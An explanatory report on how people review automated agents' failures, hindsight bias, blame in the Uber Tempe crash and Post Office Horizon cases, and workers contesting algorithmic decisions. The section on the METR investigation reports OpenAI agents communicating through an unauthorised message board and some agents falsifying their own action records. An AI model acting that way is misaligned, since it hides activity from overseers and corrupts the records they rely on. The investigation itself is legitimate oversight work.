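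1. Define the rules of the review and the situation.
2. Explain the agent's objective.
3. Establish what should happen in the next part of the task.
4. Identify what did happen.
5. Examine why it happened.
6. Decide what to learn from it, such as what the agent should do differently.
7. After reviewing all the decisions, draw overall lessons.

The reviewer repeats steps 3 to 6 for each decision or short group of decisions. In the refund job, she might see that the payment system was slow to confirm a refund. Before reading on, she would write that the agent should check the ledger and pay again only if no payment appears. If the trace then shows that the agent sent a second payment request without checking the ledger first, she has a specific action to question. Someone who only asks whether the plan looks sensible could easily miss it.

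*Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI* (Khanna, Dodge and colleagues, 2022) compared this procedure with unstructured review. The researchers recruited 65 people who had played strategy games but had never taken a course in AI, and randomly assigned 33 to the procedure. Everyone watched an agent play a version of StarCraft II and saw the same diagram of its reasoning at two decisions. The diagram contained ten faults, such as predictions that broke the rules of the game. The faults came from the agent's real behaviour, but the researchers exaggerated some to make them easier to notice.

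Participants using the procedure described what each problem was, why it had occurred and what they would change. They could label problems, and they had to finish one row of the diagram before starting another. The other participants could move around the diagram freely.

| Average result | Procedure | Unstructured review |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Recall, the share of the ten faults found | 23% | 8% |
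| Precision, the share of reports that were real faults | 18% | 12% |

The procedure helped with all ten faults, and precision rose as well, so the extra reports were not just guesses. Khanna and colleagues estimated that participants using the procedure had almost six times the odds of finding a given fault, and their recall was about three times as high. These participants still missed more than three quarters of the faults on average, so following the steps does not guarantee an adequate review.

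They also spent significantly longer on the task, which may explain part of the gain. Both groups had to predict the agent's next move, so the experiment does not show whether writing down an expectation first helps. The benefit could have come from the questions, the labels or the need to finish each row. The researchers had also told everyone that the agent would lose and asked them to look for problems. The procedure might help the manager investigate the customer's complaint, but the experiment does not show that it would have helped the clerk notice the missing payment.

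### Participants with nothing at stake

None of these experiments used workers who were accountable for the result. The participants were technology employees, other professionals, game players and people recruited online. Those in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' first study came closest to acting on what they found, because they could correct the agent and ran a task of their own. Participants in the XAgen study revised the agents' instructions. But no mistake in either study affected anyone's refund, pay or disciplinary record.

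Responsibility could make people read more carefully, but it could also give them a reason to prefer one explanation. The clerk benefits if the trace shows that the agent caused the errors, while a manager who chose the agent may prefer to find that the clerk should have checked the ledger. The experiments cannot show how such motives affect what people find in a record.

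## Finding out what happened after a failure

Knowing that there was an error helps the manager find it, but makes it harder to judge the clerk fairly. He may feel that anyone would have checked the ledger. Psychologists call this *hindsight bias*. People who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how likely that outcome looked beforehand.

### Fischhoff's experiments

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, reports three experiments with students in Israel. In the first, students read about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and then estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. One group read only the passage. Four other groups also read a final sentence that presented one of the outcomes as the true one. Each of these four groups read a different outcome, so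 three of them read a false one.

One set of 100 students gave these average estimates for the war.

| Outcome | Students with no report of the outcome | Students told that it had happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate with no peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across four events. Being told an outcome raised the average estimate of its likelihood every time, by a mean of 10.8 percentage points, and roughly doubled its estimated odds. The increase was largest for unlikely outcomes. The reported outcome also affected which facts the students thought mattered. Those who believed the British had won rated the importance of British officers learning caution only after sharp defeats at 5.78 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.11 among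 those who believed the Gurkhas had won.

Trying to ignore the outcome hardly helped. In the second experiment, 80 students learned an outcome and had to answer as if they did not know it, but their estimates were still 9.2 points too high on average. In the third, 94 students guessed how other students, who did not know the outcome, had answered. Those who had read an outcome guessed 8.7 points higher than those who had not. The manager is in much the same position when he asks what the clerk should have realised.

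Later attempts to repeat the work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one success and two failures. Chen and colleagues confirmed the second experiment's finding with 890 people in 2021, but Seda and colleagues concluded in 2025 that the original finding had low replicability. The bias is plausible enough to justify a precaution, though nobody knows how far it would shift a manager's judgment of a clerk. A simple precaution would be to show a colleague several agent summaries, including the one from the failed batch, without saying which batch failed, and ask what she would check in each.

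### What the operator could see

David Woods and colleagues, quoted in a commentary printed with Fischhoff's paper, argue that reviewers who know the outcome simplify the practitioner's problem. They overlook the uncertainties and the competing demands on her attention, so the correct choice seems obvious. Many accident investigators therefore try to reconstruct the operator's situation moment by moment. They ask what the displays showed, what else she had to do, and what she had reason to expect before judging whether her next action made sense.

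This is partly a matter of fairness, but it also leads to better repairs. If nothing on the clerk's screen suggested a double payment, a warning letter won't stop the next clerk from making the same mistake. Fischhoff similarly calls it "unfair and self-defeating" to punish people who err in a fallible system without improving the system.

The objection is that this approach can excuse real negligence. If an operator wasn't looking, a reviewer who reconstructs only what she saw will find that her inaction made sense. The reviewer also has to ask what she would have seen if she had done the job as instructed. But an employer can tell operators to check every payment and leave no time for it, so the reviewer should also ask whether an ordinary worker could have followed the instructions for a whole shift.

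### Tempe: detailed records and a distracted operator

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car with Uber's automated driving system struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reported on the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

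Its investigators had the driving system's data, video of the road and of the operator, the log of the tablet she used to interact with the system, and her phone records. They also checked the car's movements against separate recorders that Volvo had built into it. From these sources they put together a timeline of the last six seconds.

| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
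| 6 | Has not yet detected the woman | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects her and classifies her as a vehicle | Is looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Switches between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other" | Is looking down |
| 1.2 | Identifies an emergency, but holds back braking for one second and gives no alert | Is looking down |
| About 1 | Is still holding back braking | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Is looking at the road |
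| 0.02 | Disengages | Turns the steering wheel |

Whenever the system reclassified the woman, it discarded her earlier positions, so it never detected that she was crossing. Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing outside crosswalks. Uber had added the one-second delay because it worried about braking for false alarms, and it relied on the operator to act during that second. Volvo's emergency braking switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. In a Volvo simulation that assumed perfect sensors, the emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations.

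The alert was useless, but the operator's job was to watch the road without one. She looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, and her phone records showed she was streaming a television programme. She told investigators that she had been using the tablet just before the crash and that her personal phone was in her purse. But the tablet's log contained no input from her in the last 19 minutes, and the video showed her putting a phone in the centre console before the drive. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

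Even these records could mislead, because a video can show less than the operator could see. In the forward video, the woman becomes visible only about two seconds before impact, which might suggest that nobody could have done much. But investigators who went to the road at the same time of night could see considerably further than the video suggested.

The NTSB identifies the causes of accidents but does not assign fault or legal liability, and US law keeps its reports out of civil suits for damages over an accident. It found that the probable cause of the Uber crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency. They also included the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk while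 impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

Uber had reduced the crew from two operators to one, and it rarely used its recordings to check whether operators followed the rules. This operator had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, had no reprimands and had received a performance award. Her longest look down that evening lasted 26.5 seconds, during the first lap, on the same stretch of road as the crash. It harmed nobody, but it was worse conduct than the five-second glance before the crash if the outcomes are set aside. If Uber had reviewed its video regularly, it might have discovered such a habit weeks earlier.

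### Horizon: operators without the records

Subpostmasters, mostly self-employed contractors who ran local branches of the British Post Office, had to defend themselves with far less evidence. From around 2000 they kept their accounts on Horizon, an ordinary accounting system that Fujitsu supplied and that did not use AI. When a branch had less cash than Horizon showed, the Post Office generally demanded that the subpostmaster make up the difference. It also prosecuted many subpostmasters for theft or false accounting. British courts convicted more than 900 people in cases linked to Horizon.

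A shortfall might mean that money was missing or that the figure was wrong. To find out which, a subpostmaster needed a complete list of the transactions and any changes to them. Branches could print some reports, but Fujitsu kept the fuller audit data and supplied it only to the Post Office. The Post Office often failed to obtain this data or to disclose it to the people it accused.

Lee Castleton, who ran a branch in Bridlington, phoned the Post Office helpline 91 times about shortfalls he could not explain. The Post Office sued him for about £25,000. He represented himself, and because he had signed the branch accounts, the judge required him to prove they were wrong. He lost in 2007 and had to pay the Post Office's costs of £321,000, which bankrupted him.

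In 2019 the High Court found that faults in Horizon had caused false shortfalls. It also emerged that Fujitsu staff could remotely insert transactions into a branch's accounts, and that in the older version of Horizon these could look like the subpostmaster's own work. In the first volume of its final report, published in 2025, the public inquiry led by Sir Wyn Williams concluded that some Post Office employees, including senior ones, knew or should have known that the older version could make errors, while the Post Office went on treating its data as accurate.

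Hindsight bias may have made this worse. In Fischhoff's first experiment, a false report of the outcome changed people's judgements just as a true one did. An investigator who accepts that £25,000 is missing will readily find signs of theft in a branch's untidy paperwork or a subpostmaster's debts, even if the branch never lost the money. Investigators therefore need to establish first whether the reported failure happened, using evidence from outside the system that reported it.

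### The moral crumple zone

The term *moral crumple zone*, which Passi and Singh apply to people in the clerk's position, comes from Madeleine Clare Elish, who studies the social effects of automation. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) argues that the person nearest to an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for its failure, despite having had little control over it, which protects the system and the organisation behind it. Elish's examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 and the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. An investigator can check separately how much control the person had and how much of the blame they received.

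The Tempe operator had more control than the term suggests. She could have braked or steered at any time, and she chose to watch television. But Uber had given her a task that people do badly, for reasons Bainbridge had described 35 years earlier, and had removed both the colleague and the emergency braking that might have made up for a lapse. The NTSB's findings reflect both her failures and Uber's. Prosecutors, however, decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging Uber, while the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She was the only one to face a criminal penalty, but she deserved some of the blame, so her case fits the term only partly.

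The Horizon case fits Elish's idea much better. Subpostmasters could not inspect the software, correct it or see who else had changed their accounts, yet they had to repay the shortfalls, and some went to prison. Blaming them also protected Horizon's reputation, because every repayment or conviction made the system's figures look sound. The case goes beyond Elish's idea in one respect, because some subpostmasters took the blame for losses that had never occurred.

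The concept is not enough to decide an individual case, because someone with little control over a system may still have done something wrong. Only records can show what she did and what the system did. When the Court of Appeal reviewed 42 Horizon convictions in 2021, it quashed 39 and upheld three in which it found that the reliability of Horizon's data had not been essential to the prosecution.

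### Too many records to read

Investigators of AI agents may have plenty of records and still struggle to use them. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents had communicated through an unauthorised message board. They spent six days at OpenAI on behalf of METR, which evaluates AI systems.

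OpenAI gave them about 1.2 million entries from the message board. Many were fragments of files, and together the entries made up more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI also gave them about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and written reasoning. Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long.

At first the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the steps it already knew about. Selecting transcripts this way introduces hindsight bias, because it favours agents whose actions fit the known outcome. OpenAI later added 1,196 transcripts, chosen by whether the agent had used the message board. To test how complete the records were, Wijk and colleagues took 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had written each one. They estimate that they had a little over 90% of the relevant agents' activity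 on the board. Most transcripts had gaps, partly because resets of the agents' working environments had wiped recent activity.

The transcripts included approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. Wijk and colleagues estimated when each action happened and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. When over a thousand agents are working at once, the order of events is often the only clue to which agent influenced which.

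In roughly 7% of transcripts, an agent had also falsified part of its own record, making it appear that it ran one command when a different one had run. The investigators found only small, obvious tests of this, but could not rule out subtler cases. The usual advice to trust the tool calls in a trace over the agent's prose therefore holds only if the agent cannot alter the log.

Three people could not read all this in six days, so they had AI agents do most of the analysis, using credits worth about $400,000. The agents produced well over a thousand pages. One overlooked a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about, which could make its conduct seem more innocent. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident. Wijk and colleagues say they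 cannot rule out that the model misled them, and that they are less confident of their findings than they would be if the incident had been simple enough to investigate by hand.

The investigators' independence was also limited. OpenAI set the dates in scope, agreed to seven questions and could remove non-public information, though the investigators state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. They could not question the main model because OpenAI had withdrawn it from use. METR depended on an invitation, whereas the NTSB investigates under a mandate from Congress. According to The Decoder, METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and have the most serious ones investigated in depth, ideally by independent researchers.

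### Records to keep before anything goes wrong

An employer cannot create most of this evidence after a failure. Four kinds of record would have helped most in these cases, and a shop that uses a refund agent could keep all of them.

The record should give the time of every action, using synchronized clocks. Investigators in Tempe could compare the operator's glance with the system's alert because both could be placed on one timeline. Office records can be less precise than hundredths of a second, but they need to show whether a double payment left the account before or after the clerk took over.

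Anyone investigating a failure also needs to know who or what acted under each login. The simplest solution is to give the agent its own login. If the agent has to use the clerk's, the payment system should mark each action the agent takes. It should also mark the actions of technical staff who can change her records. Subpostmasters had no reliable way to show that someone else had made an entry that seemed to be theirs.

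The shop should record the version of the software, including the model, its instructions and its permissions. After the Tempe crash, Uber changed its system to keep an object's earlier positions when the classification changed, so a test of the new version would not have reproduced the fault. The NTSB's report names the exact version in the car. An office agent can also change if someone rewrites its instructions the day after a complaint. The shop should keep a working copy of the old version so that an investigator can test it.

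Employers are perhaps most likely to overlook the record of what the operator saw. Uber's data included a video of everything on the tablet's display. The shop should keep the summary the clerk read and any warnings she received, and note whether she could open the ledger and whether she did. Filming her eyes would be excessive, and an employer could easily use the footage as another way to score her.

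The agent should not be able to edit these records, and neither the clerk nor her manager should control the only copy. The shop also has to keep the records for longer than customers usually take to complain, and let the person it accuses read them.

Even with all these records, the manager would have to decide whether the clerk should have opened the ledger. He would need the instructions and hourly target she had that day, so the shop should keep old versions of those too.

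## Challenging a decision while the work is under way

The clerk did not notice the refund agent's errors in time to challenge them. In other cases, a worker can see at once that an automated decision is wrong. Suppose a customer returns a coat, and the shop's software marks the refund "refuse" because its records show the coat arrived after the 30-day limit. The courier's record shows it arrived on day 28. The clerk has four ways to respond.

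| Response | What the clerk does | What she needs | What she risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override | Pays the refund | Permission, and evidence that the software is wrong | Blame if she is mistaken, and a lower score if the shop counts overrides against her |
| Objection | Asks her manager to change the decision | A manager she can reach, and time to wait for an answer | Missed targets, or a reputation for being difficult |
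| Workaround | Enters the payment as a goodwill gesture, which the software does not check | Knowledge of a gap in the system | Discipline for a false entry, even though the shop owed the money |
| Compliance with recorded disagreement | Refuses the refund and notes the courier's date in the file | A record that somebody reads and nobody can quietly delete | Blame for going along with a decision she knew was wrong |

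A note in the file may be enough to contest a refused refund, because the shop can still pay it next week, but it is a poor choice when obeying the decision could injure someone. *South Korean Nurses' Experiences of Speaking up for Patient Safety* found that nurses relied mainly on the official reporting system instead of speaking up directly. A report can help prevent the next incident but may come too late for the current patient.

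The workaround gets the customer her money today, but it hides the fault, because whoever maintains the software sees a goodwill payment and has no reason to check the date.

### Speaking up to a person

Most research on challenging decisions during work comes from aviation and medicine. The *authority gradient* is the difference in status between people who work together. When this gradient is steep, junior staff may only hint at a problem, or say nothing.

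In December 1978 a United Airlines crew circled near Portland, Oregon, for about an hour while the captain dealt with a landing-gear fault. The flight engineer warned that another 15 minutes would leave them very low on fuel, but neither he nor the first officer insisted on landing. The aircraft ran out of fuel and crashed, killing ten people. The NTSB blamed the captain for failing to monitor the fuel and respond to his crew's warnings. It also found that the other two had either failed to grasp how serious the shortage was or failed to communicate their concern. It recommended training junior crew in assertiveness and captains in participative management.

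*Graded assertiveness* means starting with a mild objection and becoming more direct if nothing changes. *Intraoperative Tension Pneumothorax in a Trauma Patient*, a training exercise for anaesthetists, describes the version used in TeamSTEPPS, a teamwork programme for hospitals. The speaker firmly and respectfully states the concern, the problem and a solution. If she is ignored, the *two-challenge rule* requires her to raise the concern again and make sure the other person acknowledges it. After that she uses stronger phrases, such as "I am uncomfortable" and "This is a safety issue", or goes to someone more senior.

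Training people to challenge a supervisor can change what they do, at least in a simulation. Friedman, Perelman and McLuckie (2017), in *Challenging authority during an emergency*, compared trainee anaesthetists who had received this training with others who had received only general teamwork training. Those taught to challenge performed better in a simulated emergency.

Many studies measure what participants say about speaking up rather than whether they do it. *Speaking up for patient safety by hospital-based health care professionals*, a 2014 review, found two training studies in which trainees' behaviour improved, and three in which more participants said they felt able to speak up. Someone can leave a course feeling able to object and still stay silent when a consultant is in a hurry. Violato (2022), in *A longitudinal study on the impact of simulation on positive deviance*, interviewed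 ten paramedics and respiratory therapists 19 to 24 months after a simulation. They believed it had helped them, but the interviews could not show whether they spoke up more than colleagues who had not taken part.

Persistence seems to be especially hard to teach. In a Canadian simulation, 50 student respiratory therapists watched an actor playing an anaesthetist put a patient in danger. The researchers counted a challenge as successful only if the student objected explicitly three times, and 37 students did. Practice in a virtual simulation made no detectable difference. Students did better at a college where one instructor had them practise speaking up from the start of the course. Of the 25 successful students who returned for a second simulation, only 16 succeeded again.

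Even these results may be too favourable. *A behavioural study of obedience in health professional students* used a similar simulation, but the actors tended to be dismissive rather than authoritative, and the staff running it wondered whether this had made the actors easier to challenge. Evidence from real wards is scarce. In *Simulation-enhanced nurse mentoring to improve preeclampsia and eclampsia care*, a study in Bihar, India, a mentor reported that nurses used the two-challenge rule with doctors, for example by objecting that the drug a doctor had ordered would not prevent a woman's convulsions. This shows that nurses can use the rule at work, but not how often it changes the treatment.

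Training also doesn't remove some of the reasons people stay silent. *Implementation and survey evaluation of a new safety concern escalation pathway*, a 2025 study of nursing teams, lists hierarchy, fear of retribution and the belief that speaking up will have no effect among the factors that influence whether staff raise concerns. Any of these may still give nurses good reason to stay silent, even when they know exactly what to say.

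### When the decision comes from software

A captain can weigh a first officer's objection and answer it. If the captain has a good reason for the decision, the first officer learns it and can stop worrying. The captain can also respond to a hint. In an obstetric simulation, junior staff relied mainly on indirect challenges, and the senior doctors were highly receptive to them.

A scheduling or scoring system usually accepts only the inputs its designers planned for. If the clerk's screen has no field for the courier's date, she cannot enter the one fact that would change the decision. The two-challenge rule calls for repeating a concern because a busy person may have missed it the first time. Repeating it does not help when the software has no field for it.

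Some newer systems accept objections in ordinary language. A clerk could tell a chatbot that the coat arrived on time, and it might well agree. This helps little if the chatbot cannot change the decision, but a system that reverses its decision whenever someone objects confidently would be no better.

The last step of graded assertiveness, going to someone more senior, still applies, but with software it should come first. The employer therefore has to name a person who can change the decision and will answer before the deadline. Many airlines also allow the second pilot to take control if the flying pilot does not respond properly to two challenges. A similar rule could let a shop clerk pay a disputed refund, up to a set amount, if no manager answers within an hour.

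### How often people override, and how often they are right

Hospitals have some of the best figures on overrides, because their prescribing software records each warning and what the clinician did about it. In 2014 Karen Nanji and colleagues reported that clinicians treating outpatients in the United States overrode 53% of about 157,000 warnings. Reviewers judged about 53% of a sample of those overrides appropriate. A later study by Nanji's team looked at three kinds of warning for hospital inpatients. Clinicians overrode 73% of the warnings, and about 60% of those overrides were appropriate.

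The averages cover large differences between types of warning. In the outpatient study, reviewers judged 92% of overrides of allergy warnings appropriate, but only 12% of overrides of warnings about kidney function. A hospital that tried to reduce all overrides would stop many correct ones. It would do better to remove the allergy warnings that clinicians rightly ignore and find out why they dismiss the ones about kidneys. A reviewer's judgement that an override was appropriate doesn't prove that the patient did well.

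Warehouse workers override much less often. Jiankun Sun and colleagues reported in 2022 that packers at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, departed from the software's packing instructions for 5.8% of packages. These departures slowed the work on average. Some packers had information the software lacked, while others found its instructions too difficult to carry out, for instance when the items barely fitted into the box.

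Alibaba then treated the packers' overrides as information about its instructions. It tested software that predicted when a packer would switch to a larger box and assigned a larger one from the start. In a randomised trial on packages where a switch was likely, the share that packers moved to a larger box fell from 29.5% to 23.8%, and average packing time fell by 4.5%.

A study of work resembling dispatch tests more directly whether people override the right decisions. Staff at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, use a computed risk score to help decide which calls need an investigation. A technical fault made some of the scores wrong. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues found in 2020 that staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even where departing from it required a supervisor's approval. Like the clerk with the courier's record, and unlike a worker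 who sees only the software's decision, the staff had other evidence to use, since they had the caller's account and could look up the family's records.

In these three workplaces, software made recommendations and staff had some authority to override them. Their override rates are weak evidence about workers who face a penalty for refusing instructions.

### What an override costs

A worker deciding whether to override the software has to consider the penalty for each kind of mistake. Suppose a clerk loses ten points from her accuracy score if she accepts a wrong decision, and ten if she overrides a correct one. If *p* is the probability that the software is wrong, she loses 10*p* points on average by accepting and 10(1 − *p*) by overriding. She should override whenever *p* is above 50%.

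Now suppose she must justify each override in writing, but not each acceptance, and the lost time is equivalent to losing four points. Overriding is then worthwhile for her only if 10*p* > 4 + 10(1 − *p*), that is, if *p* is above 70%. If the shop also blames the software for any wrong decision she accepts, she loses nothing by accepting and should never override, however sure she is.

In practice, workers who refuse an app's instructions can face severe penalties, including lost income. *Algorithmic management and worker agency* (Dasgupta, Carbery and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which delivery couriers who often rejected orders, or delivered late, received fewer offers of work. Poorly ranked riders for Deliveroo and Foodora lost access to the best shifts, and some workers reported losing part of their fee for leaving the app's recommended route. Couriers also have little time to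 work out whether an offer is reasonable before they must accept or reject it. These reports don't show how many justified refusals the penalties prevent.

An employer that wants honest overrides could ask staff to explain a random sample of their acceptances as well as their overrides, and count the time this takes as part of the job. It should also not treat an override as an error until someone has checked it. If overrides fall after the employer introduces a penalty, the software may have improved, or staff may have stopped correcting it.

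### Automated rates in Amazon's warehouses

In Amazon's fulfilment centres, where workers store, pick and pack orders, the automated judgement is a score that changes all day. *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (Cheon and Erickson, 2025) reports a two-year ethnographic study of these workers' working lives. Cheon followed three online communities run by workers and interviewed 16 people from 16 different centres. She had no access to the warehouses, so the study relies on workers' accounts of the system rather than its records.

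A worker's *rate* is the number of tasks she completes in an hour. According to the online discussions, new pickers had to collect just over 200 items an hour, rising to 420 in peak season. Software also records *time off task*, the gaps in which a worker scans nothing. She may have to explain a gap to a manager once it reaches three to five minutes. One interviewee said that more than two hours of recorded gaps meant instant dismissal.

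The record could be wrong, because scanners logged people out without warning and a stopped conveyor belt counted against the workers who depended on it. One woman's manager asked why she had been on a break for an hour when she had been working. The manager accepted her answer, and she thought this was because they had a good relationship. Another worker said that managers sometimes believed his explanations and sometimes gave him a verbal warning for a gap that was not his fault.

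Unlike many platform workers, Amazon's workers can object to a person. But a recorded gap stays on the record unless the worker can explain it, and the manager can reject her explanation without evidence. Cheon and Erickson call the manager a "context prober", who decides whether circumstances excuse a bad number. Managers could also edit the records, and one interviewee said that some managers hid hours to improve their own figures.

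Many workers used what they called tricks instead of arguing. A picker who received a route with long walks could log out for five minutes, wait for the system to give it to someone else, and log back in to get a better one. A worker storing ten copies of a book could scan one copy ten times and shelve the whole pile at once. Another printed the barcodes for items and shelves and scanned them from one spot. Friends at neighbouring stations scanned items for each other so that toilet trips would not appear as time off task.

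Cheon and Erickson compare these tricks to the "work games" that the sociologist Michael Burawoy observed in a factory. Workers there competed with themselves to beat their quotas, which made the day more bearable and produced more for the company. Most of the Amazon tricks similarly help a worker reach her rate, so she resists the tracking system but accepts its target.

These tricks can harm a worker in ways she may not see until later. If she reaches her rate by printing barcodes, her records make it look as if an ordinary picker can reach it by walking, and the company can cite her own numbers if she objects that the target is too high. The scans also give a false record of where she was and when, which could harm her if she has to account for a missing item. The tricks can also make more work for colleagues, since someone else has to walk the route she avoided.

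The sixteen interviews show why a worker might prefer a trick to an objection. The trick works immediately and does not depend on whether her manager likes her. But if he catches her, he has a much better reason to give her a warning than if she had only had a slow morning. One interviewee had friends who lost their jobs on the spot for sitting in the break room while clocked in. Sixteen interviews cannot show how common any of this is, and people who join an online forum about their job may have more complaints or more tricks than other workers.

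### When workarounds tighten the rules

Dasgupta and colleagues studied workarounds from the company's side, through 37 interviews with 17 current and former managers at ten food and grocery delivery platforms. The managers described a "cat and mouse" contest in which couriers found gaps in the software and the platforms closed them, often with rules that applied to everyone.

| What some couriers did | How a platform responded | Effect on other couriers |
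|---|---|---|
| Rejected orders until the fee rose | Capped the fee, at £45 on one platform | A limit on what they can earn from an order |
| Faked their location | Released new versions of the app with tighter location checks | Closer monitoring |
| Marked orders as delivered without delivering them | Required a two-digit code at handover | Extra time on a delivery |
| Rented or duplicated accounts | Required facial recognition at regular intervals | Repeated identity checks |

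Dasgupta and colleagues argue that couriers who exploit a gap may be doing unpaid testing for the platform, because they reveal weaknesses that it then removes. Like Alibaba, the platform can learn from workers who depart from its instructions, but it uses what it learns to restrict them.

The fee cap best supports this argument because the couriers were contesting a price by refusing to work for it. The handover code is stricter for everyone but can still be worth having, because marking undelivered food as delivered is fraud and the code protects customers and honest couriers as well as the platform. One manager said the code had cut the problem from about 2% of orders to about 0.2%.

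The interviews support the claim that workarounds can strengthen a system, but not that they usually do. Managers can describe only the workarounds they noticed, so any that still work are missing from the study. Platforms also let some continue for years. One manager recalled that in 2015 and 2016 his company ignored a lot of fraud it knew about because the business was growing. Dasgupta and colleagues did not interview couriers or compare their pay before and after a change, so the size of the harm to other couriers is unknown.

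Still, a worker who relies on a gap can lose it without notice. *How Platform Workers Contest Algorithmic Management*, a study of Uber drivers, collected 275 notes announcing new versions of the Uber app between October 2016 and September 2023, about three a month. Any of those updates could have closed a gap, though many probably had nothing to do with how Uber manages drivers.

Open protest, by contrast, sometimes led to talks between some platforms and riders' representatives. One manager said of strikes that "the algorithm can't fix that", and that his company had to find out why riders had stopped working. Another was more concerned about his company's reputation, especially among investors, than about lost orders. He dismissed the losses from one strike as "peanuts", so the cost of lost orders does not explain the platforms' response. Dasgupta and colleagues suggest that strikes may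 win more dialogue and concessions than individual workarounds, though the managers may have had reason to present their companies as willing to listen.

Strikers also state a demand, whereas a workaround leaves managers to interpret an odd pattern in the data. If the clerk and her colleagues enter every wrongly refused refund as a goodwill gesture, their manager will eventually notice that goodwill payments have doubled. He may then limit those payments while the software goes on recording the wrong dates.

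## What a worker needs in order to contest a decision

A worker cannot override or work around a decision that has already taken effect. Suppose the four refund errors push the clerk's accuracy score below the shop's minimum, and the software issues a written warning. She could ask how to avoid another warning, or argue that she should not have received this one.

*Recourse* is what a person can change about herself or her conduct to get a better decision next time. *Contestability* is how effectively she can demand that a decision already made be reversed. An explanation may help with only one of these. For example, "With two fewer errors, you would have had no warning" gives a clerk a target for next month, but to contest the warning, she needs to know which of the errors the agent made before she took over.

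Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, point out that recourse assumes cooperation, because the person accepts the decision and asks what she could do to get a better result. Someone who contests a decision suspects an error, and the organisation may not want her to find it. Huang and Grote distinguish both recourse and contestation from justification, which concerns whether the organisation should use the system at all. Evidence that a system is right 95% of the time may help to justify using it, but doesn't show a worker whether the decision she is contesting is among the 5% that are wrong.

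### Information or procedure?

Huang and Grote define contestability narrowly, as giving a person information she can use to demand that the organisation revoke a decision about her. This could be the data on file or the uncertainty of the software's output, and it need not explain how the software works. It must show a serious enough possibility of error to trigger a review, but need not prove the decision wrong.

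*Contestable AI by Design* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2022) defines contestable AI more broadly, as AI that is open to human intervention throughout its life, with a procedure that connects the people subject to decisions with those who control the system. *Contestable Camera Cars* (2023), a design study of AI in public services, cites the argument that a "human in the loop" is not enough without an exchange between the two sides. A manager who approves a warning to the clerk before it goes out is in the loop, but the clerk has no chance to answer him.

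The narrow definition does not require the employer to reply. A shop could meet it by giving the clerk the whole ledger, even if it then ignored her letter. Huang and Grote accept that her success depends on conditions such as legal protection, but they do not include those conditions in their definition. They also assume a fully automated decision, which leaves out the harder case of a manager who relies on a score. The broader definition covers the procedure but does not specify what the clerk must know when she uses it, so she could get a courteous hearing without knowing enough to argue her case.

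### From an explanation to a remedy

Many researchers expect explanations to help people contest decisions. For a worker, the argument needs five premises:

1. The worker learns of the decision.
2. The explanation reveals an error if there is one.
3. The worker can prove the error.
4. Someone with authority considers the proof.
5. A reversal repairs the harm.

If all five conditions hold, explaining decisions lets workers get wrong ones corrected. But if 80% of the wrongly judged workers who reached each step got past it, only about a third would get past all five (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

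**The worker needs to know about the decision.** A dismissal is hard to miss, but a worker may never learn that software has started offering them less work. For *The Algorithmic-Human Manager*, Kumar and Narayanan (2026) interviewed 16 gig workers in Delhi and Bengaluru, along with 21 platform executives, business leaders, worker advocates and others. Some interviewees described platforms that slowed a worker's orders just as the worker approached a bonus, which would look to the worker like an ordinary drop in demand.

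Workers may also misunderstand who made a decision. When Kumar and Narayanan asked who distributed orders and set pay, workers named supervisors, store managers and "a team in Bangalore", although software did much of this. The workers were partly right, since people write the rules that the software applies. The campaign group Privacy International proposes that employers state with each decision whether it was fully automated, supported by an algorithm or made without an algorithm.

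**The worker needs an explanation that reveals any error.** A *counterfactual explanation* describes a change in the facts that would have led to a different result. Suppose a platform suspends a courier for suspected fraud because he marked 20 deliveries as complete when he was far from the customer's address. The explanation might be that he would have kept his account if he had done this only 19 times. Such explanations are easy to produce and understand.

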